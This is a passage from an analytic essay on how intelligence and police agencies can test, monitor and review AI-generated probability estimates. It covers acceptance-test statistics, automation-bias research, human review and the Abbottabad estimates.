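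The legal tests for arrest can't be reduced to a percentage either. American officers need probable cause, which the Supreme Court said in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) can't be defined precisely or expressed as a percentage. In England and Wales, an officer arresting someone without a warrant generally needs reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an offence and to believe the arrest is necessary. The officer must be able to state those grounds, which is difficult with only a score. An officer can use the formula to judge that an arrest would be unwise, but still needs the legal grounds to make one.

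### An acceptance test for confident claims

Before anyone acts on a system's most confident claims, the agency should make it pass an acceptance test. Suppose the agency requires that fewer than 5% of the claims rated 95% or higher are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, the chance of getting n independent claims right in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. That chance first drops below 5% at 59 claims:

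0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

So if the system gets 59 out of 59 claims right, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The agency would need 299 claims without an error to show that the rate is below 1%, but only 14 to show that it is below 20%, which is all the commander's threshold requires.

Good systems often fail a test that allows no errors. A system with a true error rate of 1%, one-fifth of the agency's limit, would fail 45% of the time. Allowing one or two errors makes the test fairer but requires more cases.

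| Errors allowed | Claims to check | Chance that a system with 5% errors passes | Chance that a system with 1% errors passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 5% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 5% | 87% |

The agency has to choose a row before testing starts. If it starts with the first row, finds an error at the fortieth claim and switches to the second, it gives bad systems an extra chance to pass. A vendor can also get extra chances by resubmitting. If it submits five unrelated versions, each wrong on 5% of claims, there is a 22% chance that at least one will pass the 59-claim test.

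"95% confidence" is easily mistaken for the chance that a system that passes the test is good, which also depends on how common good systems are. Suppose that one in ten systems on the market has a 1% error rate and the rest have a 5% error rate. Of those that pass the 59-claim test, 44% will be the worse kind. An agency with reason to think that most products are poor should demand a longer test.

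The 59 claims must also be independent, so they can't all come from three investigations. The agency should draw them at random from the kind of work the system will do. If the system makes such a confident claim in only one case in ten, the agency will need about 590 cases with known answers. Many agencies won't have that many, and they should say so and treat the system's 95% as untested.

Hughes and colleagues recommend that Britain create a formal accreditation programme that sets minimum standards for robustness, security, transparency and recorded bias. Each organisation would then check whether a system suits its own problem. An acceptance test belongs in that second check, because a system can meet every general standard and still give wrong answers about cargo.

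### When to test again and when to stop

A pass applies only to the system and the work that the agency tested, and both can change. The vendor may replace the model. A colleague may add "be decisive" to the standing instructions and turn the system's 70% estimates into 90% estimates. The agency may connect a new database full of duplicate reports. Smugglers may learn which signs the system relies on and start avoiding them, which can raise its error rate even if the agency changes nothing. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time, as the data they received drifted away from the data they were trained on.

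ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires US intelligence agencies to test their AI for unexpected shifts in performance, either continuously or at intervals each agency chooses. They must also audit it periodically and keep a central register of models. An agency that expects to change a system in a way that could seriously disrupt another agency's work must give at least 30 days' notice. The directive sets no error rate at which an agency must stop using a system, so each agency has to choose its own.

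One workable rule is to check 50 randomly chosen claims that the system rated 95% likely each quarter, and suspend the system if seven or more are wrong. If the error rate is still 5%, this rule will suspend the system needlessly about once in 80 quarters. If the rate has risen to 20%, the check will catch it 90% of the time. But if the rate has only doubled to 10%, a single check will catch it 23% of the time, so someone should also track the running total of errors.

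In intelligence work, outcomes may arrive too late to show that the system has changed. Staff can rerun a fixed set of old cases every week, and if the answers suddenly change, somebody has probably altered the model or the instructions. They can also track how often the system assigns high probabilities. If the share of claims at 95% jumps from 10% to 25% in a month when the evidence got no better, they should find out why before anyone relies on the new claims.

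Some events justify suspending the system after a single occurrence. If the model changes without notice, the agency no longer knows what it is using. If the system invents a source, it has shown that it can fabricate evidence, and staff need to know how that happened before they trust its other citations. A single false claim made with 95% confidence is different, because one error is little evidence about calibration. The agency can usually suspend only the affected use. The official who decides when to restart it should not be someone whose project depends on it.

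### What people do with a machine's advice

The calculations so far assume that the commander acts on the system's probability. Usually an analyst or officer stands between the system and the commander, and agencies often present this as the main safeguard. Automation bias, accepting a machine's output without the checks one would apply to other sources, weakens this safeguard. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

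Experiments in other jobs suggest that people who rely on a computer aid can miss problems it fails to flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students working without an aid.

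Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Nobody read the scans without a suggestion, so part of each gap may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones.

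Two studies come closer to police work. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software listed the most similar faces on file, and a person had to say whether the applicant was among them. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners lists of possible matches from a database. The examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list, sometimes when the true match was further down. An agency could easily shuffle the list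 before an examiner sees it.

Displaying the system's confidence helps people somewhat in deciding when to rely on it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people relied on a model more when it showed a high probability and less when it showed a low one. Their final decisions were no more accurate, though, partly because they had trouble with the same cases as the model. The display can also help only if the probabilities are sound. If a system is badly overconfident, an officer who sensibly relies on it more when it shows 95% will trust it too much.

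Explanations have helped people less than hoped in deciding when to rely on an AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from a language model raised people's confidence in its answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

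### Whether the pair beats either alone

Suppose a system is right about 90% of yes-or-no claims and an analyst about 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree and be right 72% of the time, agree and be wrong 2% of the time, and disagree 26% of the time. When they disagree, the system is right 69% of the time, so the analyst improves on the system only if she settles more than 69% of their disagreements correctly. Their combined accuracy is 80% if she always trusts herself and 85% if she settles disagreements by tossing a coin.

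*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short of it when that was the AI. An agency should therefore not assume that adding a human reviewer to a more accurate system will improve accuracy, though it may have other reasons to include one.

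Results from forecasting are more encouraging. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. Those with a strong assistant were 24–28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. This was true even when the researchers had told the strong assistant to be overconfident and ignore base rates. But one question had a large effect on the results, and six questions are too few to show that such an assistant does no harm.

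None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts using a current language model on secret files. An agency can run that test itself by giving some cases to analysts alone, some to the system alone and some to both together, then scoring all three.

### When human review is a real check

A reviewer who has to approve 60 AI-drafted summaries in an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each. If tracing one claim to its source takes ten minutes, she can't check even one claim per summary, even if the procedure requires it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that checking AI output by hand could use up all the time the AI saved. An agency that can't check everything should check the claims on which someone will act and label the rest as unchecked.

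She also needs the sources. If she sees only the summary, she can judge only whether its claims are plausible, and false claims that reach a finished draft usually are. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials called off the operation only after going back to the original data. At West Midlands Police, a reference to a football match that never took place remained even after approval at the most senior level.

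A reviewer needs real authority to stop a report. Under ODNI's directive, staff must be able to review, challenge, reject or replace what an AI system recommends, and they remain accountable for the result. An agency can easily check whether they use that power. If testing suggests that 5% of drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers have approved all 2,000 drafts they received, they have probably approved about 100 that contain one.

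It also helps if a reviewer forms her own judgement before seeing the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. These reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less, so staff under pressure may look for ways to avoid them. Writing down the first judgement also gives the agency a record of who was right when the reviewer and the system disagreed. However, this takes time, and a reviewer may stick to her first answer out of pride. An agency could reserve the practice for actions such as arrests and boardings, plus a random sample of all other cases.

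The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. A supervisor can add 40 drafts with known errors to the review queue, then remove them before anyone can act on them. If reviewers catch 12, their catch rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. ODNI has amended its analytic standards to require yearly training for analysts, but attending a course doesn't show that an analyst can catch a false claim.

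### Telling the decision-maker

In Martin's account of intelligence, decision-makers delegate their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service. If the service then delegates part of that work to software, the decision-maker has some claim to be told.

American rules are mostly similar. ODNI's directive, which it still listed in July 2026, requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. But the notification rule has a large gap because it doesn't cover free public tools that no agency has modified and that staff use on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who drafts a paragraph with a free chatbot may therefore have no duty under this directive to mention it.

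A separate standard that ODNI unveiled in December 2024 partly closes the gap. It covers publicly and commercially available information, including AI services, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*, and Federal News Network reports that it tells officers how to cite AI-generated material. But according to Hindustan Times, experts quoted after the ship incident said that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety rules, with no single standard for verifying their output.

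In Britain, Hughes and colleagues interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials used the output of a fictional AI classifier to respond to a fictional threat to an election. The officials examined the output much more sceptically than they would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose workings they couldn't interpret, and they wanted corroboration from ordinary sources. They would have used the output to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for a high-stakes decision.

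The exercise also showed that technical detail can backfire. Officials who understood AI led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One participant admitted to knowing "so little about AI" that they felt unable to decide. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a layered approach, with a main text that anyone can follow, technical annexes on request, and short optional briefings before major decisions. The advice is sensible, but it is based on what people said they wanted in a single imaginary case. Nobody measured whether the extra information led to better decisions, and attitudes may have shifted since the exercise in January 2024.

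Most interviewees thought a finished report usually needs to say only that AI played a part, because the analyst has already allowed for its weaknesses. That is probably too little when the conclusion depends on the AI. A minister who trusts AI less than the analyst does may read "this assessment used AI" and subtract 20 percentage points from a probability the analyst has already corrected, so she needs to be told about the correction.

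Hughes and colleagues would have analysts boil the technical measurements down to a model's accuracy and consistency, then combine these into one "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would feed into the usual probability terms and statement of analytic confidence. A single rating for the model could hide the fact that it is good at identifying ships and bad at identifying cargo. It would be more useful to give its record on claims like the one in the report. For the freighter, the commander's analysts might write:

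> We think the ship is about 70% likely to be carrying missile parts. A language model first suggested this after comparing the cargo list with known suppliers. It put the probability at 90%, but only 42 of its last 60 claims about cargo at that level proved correct. An analyst has since read the cargo list and both intercepts. Two other analysts judged the file before seeing the model's figure and put the probability at 60% and 75%. They disagree about whether "housing" in the second intercept means a missile part. A photograph due at 21:00 may settle this.

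This takes less than a minute to read, and it gives the commander a figure to compare with his threshold.

Some practitioners want reports to come with much more information. In The Cipher Brief, a group who build such systems propose that customers should be able to explore the rejected hypotheses and the weight given to each source, and that the agency should keep every judgement unrevised so that it can be scored. They concede that this would not in itself make analysts more accurate, though it would make errors easier to diagnose. They also claim that it would make accuracy measurable for the first time in history, but the Canadian scores from 2005 onwards disprove this. A commander with an hour to decide will not read a full record, though it is valuable to an auditor.

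### One number or several: the Abbottabad estimates

In spring 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. At one meeting, according to accounts collected by Friedman and Zeckhauser, the leader of the CIA team hunting him put the chance at 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Most people said about 80%, and some said as low as 40% or 30%. President Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

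Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the president's advisers should have given him one number. Suppose one urn holds 40% red marbles and another holds 80%, and you must draw from one of them, with each equally likely. Your chance of drawing red is 60%. Anyone who acts as if it were lower is treating the 40% urn as more likely, which contradicts the assumption. A range of estimates also always implies a single figure once someone decides how much weight to give each. The plain average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above the president's 50%. He may have leaned towards caution, or fallen back on 50/50 as people often do when a question seems too complicated.

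A plain average is reasonable here because the advisers had the same evidence. Morell said so, and attributed their different estimates to past experience. His own included the mistaken case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which had made him wary. The lowest estimate came from a "Red Team" whose job was to attack the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would give it less weight. It might have been better to ask that team only for its arguments, which were more useful than its probability.

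The argument for showing disagreement is that a single figure hides what people disagree about. An author summarised by Head Topics imagines an AI system combining the advisers' views into a 63.7% chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The decimal would suggest precision that nobody had, and the president couldn't tell from the figure which evidence the advisers doubted. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* predicts that competing AI systems will disagree much as people do, and warns that if they ever produced a consensus within a government, surprise would become more likely.

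Both sides have a point, and how much a president needs to know about the disagreement depends on his threshold for acting. If he would order a raid at any probability above 25%, every adviser's figure supports it and their differences don't affect the decision. If his threshold is 75%, the average is just below it and the advisers fall on both sides, so he should ask why they disagree.

Advisers' estimates may differ because of something that can be checked. American intelligence found the compound by tracing a man believed to be bin Laden's courier, who had said on the phone that he was "with the same people as before". Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest, as an illustration, that the chance bin Laden was there might be 80% if analysts had understood this remark correctly and 40% if they hadn't. If the first reading is twice as credible, the overall figure is 67%. Telling the president "about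 67%, and it depends mostly on this phone call" gives him a number to act on and shows him which new evidence would be worth waiting for. Waiting won't help if the advisers differ only because one of them remembers the intelligence failure over Iraq.

Obama ordered the raid while putting the odds at about 50/50. By the simple formula, the decision made sense only if he thought raiding the wrong house was no worse than leaving bin Laden free, though he had other options, including waiting. Bin Laden was there, but as Friedman and Zeckhauser note in another paper, that doesn't prove the raid was a reasonable risk. It also doesn't settle whose probability was best, because it favours the adviser who said 95% over the president's 50% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.9.
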